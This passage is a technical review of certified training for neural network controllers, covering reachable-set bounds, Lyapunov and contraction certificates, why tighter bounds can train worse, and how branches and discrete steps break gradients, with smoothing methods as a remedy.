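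While the controller learns to be safe at step 30, it may become unsafe again at step 12. Wu and colleagues therefore store every box that came close to the unsafe region in an earlier phase, along with the step where this happened, and keep these boxes in the loss.

Memory is another obstacle. The bound at step 50 depends on 50 successive copies of the controller and plant, and differentiating through all of them can exceed the memory of a graphics processor. In a method they call incremental verification, Wu and colleagues cut the horizon into stretches, start each stretch from the bounds at the end of the previous one, and differentiate only through the last stretch. In a lane-following task with a 20-step horizon, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 seconds to 25, but with a 5-step horizon it saved almost no time.

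A single controller may still fail from some starting states. Wu and colleagues group the failing boxes of starting states by the obstacle or limit they violate and retrain a copy of the controller for each group. They repeat this until every box has a verified controller. At run time, the starting state determines which controller is used for the whole run. In the hardest task, the first controller was verified for 74.7 per cent of the starting boxes, and the full collection was verified for all of them.

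| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best of five other methods | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 2 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 4 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | several |

The other five methods are safe reinforcement learning algorithms that do not use a verifier in training. The table gives the longest horizon with a proof for every starting box, so a few boxes that are hard to verify can keep the number low. In lane following, the best of the five had proofs over all 80 steps for 99.8 per cent of the starting set, so the gap is much smaller than the table's 8 steps against 80 suggests. The gap is real in the three quadrotor tasks, where the verifier could not prove any box safe over the full horizon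 in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task.

Lane following was also the only task where safety reduced reward substantially (214 against 383 for the best alternative). The proofs cover only short periods, however. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps take one second and 15 steps take 0.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues also ran 500-step simulations from 10 million starting states in each task and found no violations, which is good evidence but not a proof. The plant in these proofs is a small ReLU network, with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons, that approximates the vehicle's equations, and the proofs do not account for the error of that approximation.

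### Training for small reachable sets

Shen and Chou's reachability tool, DiffReach, combines Taylor models for the plant with CROWN bounds for the network. They penalise the size of the reachable set instead of its overlap with an unsafe region. The penalty is log(1 + W), where W is the sum of the set's widths over all state variables and all steps. The logarithm keeps the gradients manageable when some sets are thousands of times larger than others. For a controller, the data loss compares its commands and the resulting states with recordings of an existing controller. As in Wu and colleagues' method, the horizon starts short and grows during training. Meanwhile, the range of starting states begins larger than required and shrinks to the required size.

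This loss contains no safety property. Training with it makes a later proof of any property easier, but can also shrink reachable sets that were already far from unsafe states. Shen and Chou tested the loss on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a table. Over 1,000 random starting sets, the resulting models and controllers were almost as accurate as those from ordinary training, and their reachable sets were much smaller. Shen and Chou used the six-quadrotor swarm, which has 72 state variables, to test only the reachability computation, and did not train a controller at that size.

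They also use the bounds while the robot is moving. A planner samples many sequences of actions, computes a reachable set for each, and penalises those whose sets touch a forbidden area. It can then refine the best candidate with gradient steps that shrink its reachable set. In a separate test, 20 such steps reduced the volume of one set by 80 per cent. This was a larger reduction than splitting the starting box had achieved, but it took about 50 times as long as a single plain analysis. In simulation, planning with reachable sets and certified models succeeded more often than ordinary planning under large disturbances and about equally often under small ones. On a real robot arm, the planner ran about ten times a second while pushing the block. That trial was a demonstration without success counts, and the bounds apply to the learned model of the block's motion, not to the block itself.

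### A Lyapunov function in place of a horizon

These proofs all hold only up to a finite horizon, a limit that a Lyapunov function can remove. A Lyapunov function V of the state is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step until the system reaches the target. V works like energy, in that a system that keeps losing a fixed share of its energy must settle where none is left. For a loop that halves its state x at every step, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because each step divides V by four.

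In practice V decreases only in some region around the target. If that region consists of all states with V(x) below a threshold ρ, it is a region of attraction, meaning that every run that starts there stays there and converges to the target. It is also an invariant, so if it contains no unsafe state, every run from it is safe indefinitely.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the controller and V together. They require that, for every state in a box B around the target with V(x(t)) < ρ,

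V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x(t)), and x(t+1) lies in B

where κ is a fixed rate of decrease. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about half a per cent of its initial value within 50 steps. As with any invariant, the verifier has to check only a single step.

Earlier methods searched for individual states that break the condition and trained on them. This removes the faults the search can find but doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds, so the final proof can take hours. Shi and colleagues instead train on boxes of states. They define a violation that is positive only where V(x) < ρ and the condition fails, compute an upper bound on it for each box, and minimise the average of the positive bounds.

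One bound for the whole of B would be far too loose, so training begins with B split into tens of thousands of boxes. After each pass through them, it halves every box that still lacks a proof, along whichever variable gives the lowest loss. Verifiers use the same strategy, called branch-and-bound, after training. Another loss term rewards a large region of attraction. Without it, V could grow until almost no state lay below ρ, and the condition would hold only because there was almost nothing left to check.

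For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during 1.5 hours of training. By then, the bounds verified 95.6 per cent of the boxes. α,β-CROWN then used these boxes to complete the proof in 49 seconds. The best earlier method, published by Lujie Yang and colleagues in 2024, produced a controller that took 1.1 hours to verify and whose region of attraction had about a sixteenth of the volume.

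In a harder version, the controller cannot observe the quadrotor's state directly. It receives four distance readings from a laser sensor and a state estimate from a second network, so the proof must cover four state variables and four estimation errors. Verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region of attraction had 164 times the volume. In eight dimensions, that is less than double the width in each direction. By Shi and colleagues' figures, the region still fills only about a thousandth of the box B. Starting from the boxes left over from training was essential, because the same verifier had not finished after 12 hours when it started from B.

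Longer training offsets part of the saving. For this system, training took two hours instead of 7.5 minutes, though the total time still fell from 9 hours to 2.8. For the six-variable quadrotor, the total rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51. The controllers have eight neurons in each hidden layer, and no system has more than eight variables. The number of boxes needed to cover a space grows very quickly with its dimension, so Shi and colleagues suggest splitting inside the network to handle larger systems.

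### Any route instead of one target

A Lyapunov function of this kind guarantees convergence to one target state, but a drone usually has to follow a route that a planner chooses later. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains controllers for contraction instead, which means that the distance between any two runs of the controlled system shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). With the paper's rate of c = 0.1, the distance halves about every seven seconds. If one run is the planned route and the other is the actual flight, the drone converges to the route.

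The distance need not be the ordinary one. A second network learns a scale Θ(x) that varies with the state. In one dimension, contraction at rate c requires

Θ·(Θ̇ + Θ·(J + c)) ≤ 0

where J is the slope of the system's rate of change with respect to its state, and Θ̇ is the rate at which Θ changes along the motion. Multiplied out, the left side is ΘΘ̇ + Θ²J + cΘ². The two forms are equal at every state, but interval arithmetic treats them differently. Suppose Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. The factored form gives a range of −2.5 to 0, which proves contraction. The expanded form gives −2.875 to 0.75, which proves nothing, because Θ appears more often and the analysis treats each appearance as a separate unknown. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a matrix version of the factored form.

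With n state variables, the bounds form a table of n² ranges. For a quadrotor with ten variables, these ranges have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of end points. A theorem on matrices with uncertain entries reduces the number that must be checked to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel. Training started on a hundredth of the intended region, expanded each time the loss reached zero, and covered the whole region after 644 seconds.

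The result does not prove safety by itself, because the guarantee holds only while the two runs, and the shortest path between them, stay inside the certified region, and nothing in the method keeps them there. Some simulated flights left the region, though the controller brought them back. The method also places no limit on the commands.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

All four of these methods for control use linear bounds of the CROWN type. In image classification, such bounds often trained worse networks than plain intervals did. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, had already noted that training on an upper bound often led to difficult optimisation, and they turned to intervals as a simpler choice. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five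 kinds of bound systematically. These are their results for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, when each pixel may change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Bound used in training and proof | Tightness | Test images proved robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN, with intervals for the inner layers | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8 |
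| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The tightness score reflects how many images each method can certify on one ordinarily trained network as the permitted change grows. Intervals, the loosest bound, produced the best network. They also came first on colour photographs, with 29.0 per cent against 24.3 for the best alternative. But CROWN with intervals for the inner layers was slightly ahead in one of the six comparisons.

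Training with symbolic intervals gave a worse result than training with plain ones, even though symbolic intervals are strictly tighter. The problem must lie in the optimisation, because a tighter bound certifies every network that a looser one certifies, so the best network under the tighter bound cannot score lower. Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties of the loss that make it hard for gradient descent to find that network.

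One is discontinuity, meaning that the bound can jump when a parameter changes slightly. Take a single neuron with output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the parameter. For w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1, and interval arithmetic gives this bound exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line, either zero or the ReLU's input, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper bounds. When w is at or below zero, CROWN uses the line at zero and the bound is 1. When w is just above zero, it uses the other line and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 and its slope with respect to w is 1. Gradient training to raise the bound will therefore increase w little by little, although decreasing w by 0.05 would raise the bound to 1 immediately. The slope doesn't reflect the nearby jump, and a large network has many such jumps.

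The other property is sensitivity, meaning how intricately the bound depends on the weights. The upper line over an uncertain ReLU has slope u/(u − l), a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on earlier weights. Each later layer adds up many such fractions and builds new ones from the sum. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by shifting the first layer's weights along a line and finding the degree of the polynomials that appear in the bound. For intervals, the degree is always 1. For CROWN and zonotopes in a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, their formula allows a degree of up to 2,400. Such a function can have many dips where gradient descent gets stuck. Zonotope bounds have no jumps, so their poor results are more likely due to high sensitivity.

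Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds. Removing the jumps from CROWN, for example, made it looser, and none of the modified bounds outperformed intervals.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the bounds alone and changed the loss. They replaced its value at θ with the average over randomly shifted parameters:

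L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + ε), with each entry of ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

They proved that this average has no jumps and has a slope everywhere, provided the original loss does not grow too fast. Averaging also makes narrow dips shallower and turns a jump into a ramp about as wide as the noise, so the slope at nearby points reflects the jump. The result depends on the noise level. On one small network, σ = 0.000001 left a bad dip in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum vanished too.

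Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its slope in two ways. The first draws random shifts in opposite pairs, compares the loss at θ + ε and θ − ε, and moves θ towards the better side. It needs no derivative of the bound, but with 256 samples it explores only 128 directions at a time, far fewer than the number of parameters. It produced these results on a small network, as percentages of test images proved robust:

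| Images and permitted change per pixel | Intervals, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 39.0 |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

With smoothing, the tight bound did better for small changes, but plain intervals still did better for large ones. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because the runs with smoothing started from a network that had already been trained adversarially.

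The second way averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted points. It runs up to 40 times faster, but at a jump it does not reliably recover the slope of the smoothed loss. On a larger network for photographs, with changes of up to 2/255, it reached 54.9 per cent with CROWN, against 53.8 per cent for the best competing method on the same network. On a wider network the figures were 59.3 and 56.4 per cent. An interval-based method did better overall, reaching 63.2 per cent on a network with 17 million parameters, for which CROWN training was too computationally demanding.

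None of these experiments involved a controller, and the advantage of intervals may not carry over to control. In the one-parameter loop above, interval training switched the controller off. Harapanahalli and colleagues report that linear bounds gave them the best balance of accuracy, speed and trainability. The control networks are also tiny, and splitting the states into small boxes leaves fewer ReLUs uncertain, which should reduce both the jumps and the sensitivity. Long horizons increase both, because each extra step adds another copy of the controller to the calculation. That is one reason to start with a short horizon, as Wu and colleagues and Shen and Chou do.

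### What the plants have in common

Certified training needs a useful gradient from the safety loss back to the controller's parameters, so every step in between must supply one. Wu and colleagues represent the plant as a ReLU network. Shi and colleagues use known equations built from sines, products and similar operations, with commands clipped at the motor's limits. Harapanahalli and colleagues assume that the plant's equations have continuous derivatives. ReLUs and command limits have kinks, but their outputs are continuous, and training usually works despite the kinks.

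Even the block-pushing task fits this pattern, despite the abrupt contact between pusher and block, because Shen and Chou analyse a neural network that has learned the motion. They say that their framework mainly targets smooth or learned dynamics, and that systems with contact or discrete switches remain a challenge. Wu and colleagues' collection of controllers involves a discrete choice, but it happens once, before the run begins, and they train each controller separately. None of the four methods has been shown to work on a loop like VerticalCAS, where the network's output determines at every step which piece of code runs next.

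## Why branches and other discrete steps break the gradient

A single comparison can make automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients for training networks by applying the chain rule to each operation a program executes, return the wrong derivative. Suppose a motor runs from time 0 until it is switched off at time θ, between 0 and 1 second. A program picks a random moment x from that second and returns 1 if x is below θ and 0 otherwise. Its average output is the share of the second in which the motor runs, which equals θ. The derivative of that average with respect to θ is therefore 1, but automatic differentiation returns 0. *Systematically Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Bangaru, Michel and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and notes that an optimiser using this zero derivative never moves from its initial guess.

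A pathwise gradient covers only the operations on the branch a run takes. It is zero here because each run returns a constant, whose derivative is 0, and the parameter θ only decides which constant. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023), in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, explain that more samples do not help because an average of zeros is still zero. The samples' measured variance doesn't reveal the problem either, since all the samples agree in such a case and their variance is also zero (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022, *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*).

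PyTorch and JAX, two popular tools for training networks, ignore jumps of this kind, according to *Distributions for Compositionally Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Michel, Mu and colleagues, 2024). *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (Sheneman, 2026) describes a much faster system for differentiating running programs, but its gradients also cover only the operations that a run executes.

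### The missing boundary term

Let a program return f₁(x, θ) when its input x is below a boundary b(θ), and f₂(x, θ) otherwise. Let p(x) be the probability density of the inputs. When θ grows by a small amount h, the average output changes for two reasons. Runs that stay on their branch change their output by h times their pathwise derivative. The boundary also moves by h·b′(θ), so a share p(b)·b′(θ)·h of the inputs switches from the second branch to the first, and the output of each changes by f₁ − f₂. Adding the two effects and dividing by h gives

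derivative of the average = average pathwise derivative + (f₁ − f₂)·p(b)·b′(θ)

with f₁ and f₂ taken at the boundary. The last part is the boundary term. It is the size of the jump, times the density of inputs at the guard, times the speed at which the guard's boundary moves. In the motor example all three factors are 1 and the pathwise part is 0, so the boundary term is the entire derivative.

Lee, Yu and Yang (2018) prove in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* that the gradient must account for the boundary, even though inputs exactly on it have probability zero. When θ changes slightly, the inputs that cross the boundary have a total probability proportional to the change, so they affect the derivative. When the input has several dimensions, the boundary is a surface, and its contribution to the gradient is an integral over that surface.

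The gradient of a program with several branches has a boundary term for each branch. *Automatic Gradient Estimation for Calibrating Crowd Models with Discrete Decision Making* (Andelfinger and Kreikemeyer, 2024) weights each term by the share of runs that reach the branch. It also treats a branch separately for each path that leads to it, because earlier branches affect the values that its condition tests. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 pedestrians choose among four exits, and the gradient consists only of boundary terms.

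The pathwise gradient can also be wrong without being zero. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives an example program that draws s from the standard normal distribution and returns −θ²/2, plus 1 if s + θ is at least 0. The goal is to maximise its average output. The pathwise gradient is −θ, so training stops at θ = 0. The true derivative there is about 0.4, and the maximum is near θ = 0.37.

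When some parameters are used in arithmetic and others only in branch conditions, training with standard automatic differentiation changes only those used in arithmetic. Michel and colleagues fitted a bell curve with two cut-off points to an ordinary bell curve. Standard automatic differentiation improved the curve's centre but left the cut-offs at their initial values of −1 and 4, although the best values were −10 and 10. Their system, which includes the boundary terms, moved all three parameters and reached a loss more than a thousand times lower.

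Following a pathwise gradient can even make the result much worse. In an example from Suh and colleagues, the goal is for a ball to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum as possible. Following the gradient leads to stronger and stronger hits until the ball misses the bar completely.

### A worst case keeps the jump

A safety loss is a maximum over starting states, and a maximum does not smooth a jump as an average does. Consider again the program that computes z = x + 10 when the network's output y is at most 1, and z = x − 5 otherwise, with x between −5 and 5 and the requirement z ≤ 1. Suppose the network chooses the wrong branch only for the last stretch of inputs, from 5 − w to 5. A run in that stretch has a violation of x + 9, so the average violation over all inputs is

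(14w − w²/2)/10

This average falls steadily to zero as the faulty stretch shrinks. Its slope is about 1.4 when w is small and comes entirely from the boundary term. The largest violation, however, stays at 14 until no faulty input remains.

The pathwise gradient of zero is therefore wrong for the average loss, and a better method of differentiation can correct it by adding the boundary term. For the maximum in this example, zero is correct because the loss really is flat, so training needs a different loss or a different source of information.

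### Flat, then a drop to zero

Certified training minimises a verifier's bound on the worst violation, and this program's bound behaves the same way. Suppose the network's output lies between c − 2 and c + 2, where c is the only trainable parameter. The guard y ≤ 1 then divides the values of c into three ranges. When both branches are possible, the verifier joins their results into one interval.

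| Value of c | Possible branches | Bounds on z | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | z = x + 10 | 5 to 15 | 14 |
| above −1, up to 3 | both | −10 to 15 | 14 |
| above 3 | z = x − 5 | −10 to 0 | 0 |

The bound is 14 for every c up to 3 and then drops to 0. Its slope is zero at c = 0 and still zero at c = 2.99, even though a slightly larger c would be safe.

Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't help. Let the training examples follow the rule y = x/5, as before, and let the network compute y = c − 0.4x. The data loss is then c² + 3, with slope 2c. Certified training adds λ times the slope of the bound, but that slope is zero, so every update pulls c towards 0 however large λ is. Training can even make a safe network unsafe. From c = 3.5, one update with a step size of 0.1 takes c to 2.8 and raises the violation from 0 to 14.

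For this network, the true worst violation is also flat. The input x = 5 gives the lowest output, so it is the last to leave the unsafe branch, and the true worst violation stays at 14 until c exceeds 3. For a network that computes y = c + 0.4x, the last input to leave is x = −5, and the true worst violation declines from 14 at c = −1 to 4 at c = 3 before it drops to 0. Interval analysis loses this slope because it doesn't record which inputs give which outputs. A more precise analysis could recover the slope, but the final drop from 4 to 0 would remain.

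Splitting the input range replaces the single drop with many smaller ones. With 100 pieces, each 0.1 wide, one piece leaves the unsafe branch each time c rises by 0.04. The average bound over the pieces drops at those points and is flat between them, so its gradient there is still zero.

Yang and Chaudhuri tested this arrangement, with 100 pieces and joined branches, in an extended version of DiffAI. In two of their small test programs, the network affects the result only through a guard. After training on the safety loss alone, the provably safe portion (the share of analysed sets of runs that a sound analysis proves safe) was zero in both programs. The networks ranged from about 33,000 parameters to more than two million, and the larger ones did no better. All of them started with outputs on the unsafe side of the guard, and because the gradient was zero, training did not move the outputs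 to the safe side.

### Discrete steps in control code

In Yang and Chaudhuri's thermostat, the network that runs while the heating is on returns a heating power and a switch value. The power enters the equation for the room's temperature, so it has a pathwise gradient. The program uses the switch value only to decide, by comparing it with 0.5, whether the next pass through the loop heats or cools, so the switch value's gradient is zero. Training on the safety loss can therefore improve the network's choice of heating power but not its choice of when to stop heating.

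A verifier can also drop a path from its analysis. Suppose a car brakes hard whenever a network's danger score exceeds 0.8, and training on examples from quiet traffic has pushed every score below 0.8. The verifier finds that no run takes the braking branch, so it drops that branch. Even if braking is the only way to stay safe, the remaining calculation provides no gradient toward it. Adding the boundary term would not help, because no run comes close to the guard and the density there is zero. The loss may still have a usable slope on the remaining path, and training will follow it.

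Joining branches can hide which path causes a violation. One of Yang and Chaudhuri's test programs resembles a brake controller whose command z must lie between −5 and 0. The code sets z to the network's output y if y is at most 1, and to −10 otherwise. Suppose the verifier's bounds on y are −0.5 and 1.5. The first path gives a range from −0.5 to 1, the second gives −10, and the joined interval runs from −10 to 1. Both ends of this interval are constants from the code, so their gradient with respect to the network's weights is zero. The join discards the bound of −0.5, which did depend on the network. The extended DiffAI did not prove anything safe on this program either.

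An argmax is a compact way to write a set of guards. In Yang and Chaudhuri's aircraft program, a network scores four manoeuvres (cruise, left, straight and right) and the code executes the highest-scoring one. If left scores 0.50 and right scores 0.49, raising the score for right by 0.005 leaves the aircraft turning left, but raising it by 0.02 makes the aircraft turn right. VerticalCAS chooses its advisories by the same rule. Rounding has the same effect, with smaller jumps. If a valve accepts positions in steps of 0.1, the code sends 0.5 for both 0.53 and 0.54, so the derivative of the rounded position is zero there.

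Making a discrete choice at random smooths the average cost, but the pathwise gradient can still be wrong. Suppose a valve is open (z = 1) with probability θ and otherwise shut (z = 0), and the cost is 3z² − 2z³. The average cost is θ, so its derivative is 1. But a pathwise calculation uses only the slopes of the cost curve at values of z that occur, and the slope is 0 at both z = 0 and z = 1, so it gives 0. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) proves more generally that, for common discrete random variables, no weighting of these slopes gives the right gradient for every differentiable function.

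When the number of passes through a loop depends on the state, the gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose a parking routine moves a car forward by 0.1θ metres per pass and stops once the car has gone at least 10 metres. At θ = 3, the car stops after 34 passes, at 10.2 metres. The pathwise derivative treats the number of passes as fixed, so it equals 3.4. Based on that derivative, raising θ to 3.04 should move the stopping point to about 10.34 metres. But the car then needs only 33 passes and stops at 10.03 metres, so the overshoot shrinks instead of growing.

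Methods that compute the boundary term exactly tend to exclude such loops. Lee and colleagues' implementation handles programs without loops, and Bangaru and colleagues' language allows only loops with fixed limits. *GradInf* (2026), which estimates gradients of random programs, handles loops with a finite number of passes but lists unbounded recursion as an open challenge, partly because the size of a loop can vary from run to run.

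The chain rule requires a derivative for every operation, so it cannot be applied to code whose operations are hidden. For example, a drone's controller may call another company's compiled route planner, which takes a destination and returns a path. Even having the source code is not always enough. Sheneman's system does not support exceptions, input and output, or variables that the program overwrites, and Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger's tool accepts only a subset of C++. An engineer can still change the planner's input slightly and measure how the output responds. But if the planner switches between two routes, its output has flat stretches and jumps, so the measured change will often be zero.

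### When a branch does no harm

The boundary term is a product of three factors, so it is zero when any of them is zero. For each guard, we can therefore ask whether each factor is zero.

The jump is zero when both branches give the same result at the guard, as with command limits and ReLUs. If the code replaces any command above 3 with 3, the two branches agree at exactly 3. For control problems with random noise on the commands, Suh and colleagues state that the pathwise gradient is correct on average if the costs are smooth and, near any point, the plant's next state changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the current state and command. This bound rules out jumps in the plant's response.

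A branch that applies at a single point can produce the wrong derivative even if its value agrees with that of the other branch. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (2023) describes numerical code that takes a shortcut when one factor of a product is 0. Suppose a controller computes k·e, where k is a trainable gain and e is an error, but skips the multiplication and returns 0 if k is 0. The result is correct for every k. The derivative with respect to k should be e, but at k = 0 automatic differentiation returns 0, so a gain that starts at exactly zero never changes.

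Steep continuous code can be nearly as bad as a jump. If the motor's switch is replaced by a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a thousandth of a second, the average derivative is still about 1, but it comes from the rare samples that land on the ramp, where the derivative is 1,000. A batch of 50 samples misses the ramp 95 per cent of the time, and then both the estimate and its sample variance are 0. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

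The speed is zero when θ does not influence the guard. *ADEV* (2022), which presents a language for differentiating averages of random programs, treats a comparison as safe if the position of its jump depends only on the random input, not on θ. In a control loop, a guard that tests the clock or the lead car's speed meets this condition. A guard that tests the distance to the lead car does not, even if θ appears nowhere in it, because earlier commands, which depend on θ, have already changed the distance. Many guards in closed-loop code may depend on θ indirectly in this way.

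When no run comes near the guard, the density is zero, and the branch is harmless only if the network can become safe on the path it already takes. Otherwise, the same problem arises as when the braking path vanished.

Even a nonzero boundary term may not matter if the pathwise gradient points in the right direction. In another of Yang and Chaudhuri's test programs, one branch is always safe and the other computes z = 10 − y, so increasing y brings z into the safe range. The network's output both decides the branch and enters the arithmetic. The extended DiffAI reached a provably safe portion of 100 per cent on this program with all three network sizes.

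Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, combine pathwise gradients with estimates from sampled outcomes, giving less weight to whichever is noisier at each time step. Their method also performed well on standard robotics tasks without any check for jumps, and they conclude that bias from discontinuities seems to play a minimal role in these tasks. Detecting the jumps did make training more robust in test problems with deliberate discontinuities. All these experiments optimise an average reward, so they give little reassurance about a worst-case safety loss.

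Cruise control contains both kinds of branch. Its command limits are harmless, and so is the switch between speed control and spacing control if both modes issue the same command at the switching distance. If their commands differ there by 1 metre per second squared, switching a tenth of a second later changes the car's speed by up to 0.1 metres per second. A pathwise gradient omits this change at every switch. Each change is small, but in a controller that switches often, they can add up to much of a parameter's effect.

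## Replacing the code with a smooth approximation

The gradient lost at a guard can be recovered by training on a substitute program in which every branch contributes a share of the result and the shares change gradually. *Smooth Interpretation* (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2010) introduced a general way to build such a program. The method replaces the original program's output at an input x with its average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation β.

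This averaging replaces a guard such as x > a with the probability that the blurred input exceeds a. As x increases, the probability rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve that gets steeper as β shrinks. A guard that holds at only one value, such as x = 0, has probability zero for every β, so its branch disappears from the smoothed program.

### Following every branch at once

Running a program on infinitely many inputs is impossible, so smooth interpretation propagates a distribution through the code, much as a verifier propagates a box. The distribution is a list of weighted bell curves. At a guard, each curve splits into two copies, one per branch, and its weight is divided between them.

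Suppose the code keeps x if x is positive and otherwise sets it to 0. At x = 0.5 and β = 1, the blurred input is positive with probability 0.69, so the method returns 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.345. The exact average is about 0.70. The method's result is too low because it still uses 0.5 as the mean of the positive inputs, whose actual mean is higher.

The number of curves can double at every branch, so smooth interpretation keeps a fixed number by merging the pairs whose merger changes the distribution least. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger point out that merging can create states that no run reaches. For example, if a variable is 0 on the path where a heater is off and 1 on the path where it is on, the merged curve is centred on 0.5, which would mean the heater is half on. Merging can also bring back jumps, because a tiny change in a parameter may change which curves merge.

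Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama tested the method on a car's gearbox with five gears. The four unknowns were the speeds at which the controller shifts up, and each shift leaves the car without drive for 0.8 seconds. The simulation has 200 time steps and at least on the order of 2²⁰⁰ paths, of which they kept 80 curves. They searched for the best speeds with the Nelder-Mead method, which compares a function's values at a few points and needs no derivative. When all four speeds started at 40 or at 50, the search got stuck on a plateau of the real program but found good speeds on the smoothed one. When they started at 30, searching the real program gave the better result, because smoothing moves the minimum. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama therefore recommend starting with a large β and reducing it step by step.

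### Mixing the branches with a sigmoid

A simpler version, now common, leaves the input alone and mixes the results of the branches directly. The weights come from the sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which also rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. In the small program from earlier, z is x + 10 if the network's output y is at most 1, and x − 5 otherwise. The guard y ≤ 1 becomes the weight

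w = sigmoid((1 − y)/β)

and the program computes

z = w·(x + 10) + (1 − w)·(x − 5) = x − 5 + 15w

The slope of z with respect to y is now −15·w(1 − w)/β, whereas in the real program it is zero. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger note that such mixtures, unlike an average over blurred inputs, have no clear probabilistic interpretation.

The choice of β involves a trade-off. The following values are for y = 0.5, where the real program takes the x + 10 branch, and for the guard itself at y = 1:

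| β | Error in z at y = 0.5 | Slope at y = 0.5 | Slope at the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | −0.37 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 5.7 | −3.5 | −3.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −37.5 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | −375 |

A large β extends the gradient far from the guard, but the mixed program then barely distinguishes the branches. Reducing β makes the mixed program accurate almost everywhere, but its slope becomes very large near the guard and negligible elsewhere.

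Both effects matter in training. Consider again the network y = c − 0.4x, where the flat bound let certified training pull c towards 0 whatever the penalty weight λ. For the mixed program, interval analysis bounds the violation by

15·sigmoid((3 − c)/β) − 1

as long as this is positive. At β = 1 and λ = 2, training that starts at c = 0 moves up to about 3.5, where the real program is safe. With λ = 1, it stops near 0.55, where the real program is unsafe.

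If β is 0.1 from the start, the penalty's slope at c = 0 is about 10⁻¹¹, so training makes no progress. Starting with a larger β and reducing it later avoids this but can make training unstable. At β = 0.1 and λ = 2, the penalty's slope at c = 3 is −75, and one update with step size 0.1 moves c from 3 to 9.9. With a smaller step size, c settles near 3.26, where the bound reaches zero. That value fits the training examples slightly better than 3.5.

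### Why the real program needs its own proof

The mixed program can look safe when the real one is unsafe. At β = 1, x = −5 and y = 0.9, the mixed value of z is about −2.1, which satisfies the requirement z ≤ 1, but the real program returns 5. The opposite error occurs at x = 5 and y = 3, where the mixed value is about 1.8 and the real program returns 0.

The real program is safe whenever y exceeds 1. Solving for y in the mixed program gives a requirement of at least 1 + 2.64β at x = 5, which is too strict, and above about 1 − 1.01β at x = −5, which is too lenient. Shrinking β narrows the range of unsafe outputs it accepts, but however small β is, some outputs just below 1 satisfy the requirement in the mixed program and violate it in the real one. A proof that the mixed program is safe therefore does not guarantee that the real program is safe, and a verifier has to check the trained controller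 again with its original code.

Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama (2014), in *Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search*, made this final check part of the method. Their method fills in unknown constants in a program whose inputs follow a known distribution. It aims for a low expected error, and the program's safety conditions must provably hold with at least a stated probability. The method smooths the verifier's bounds rather than the program's output.

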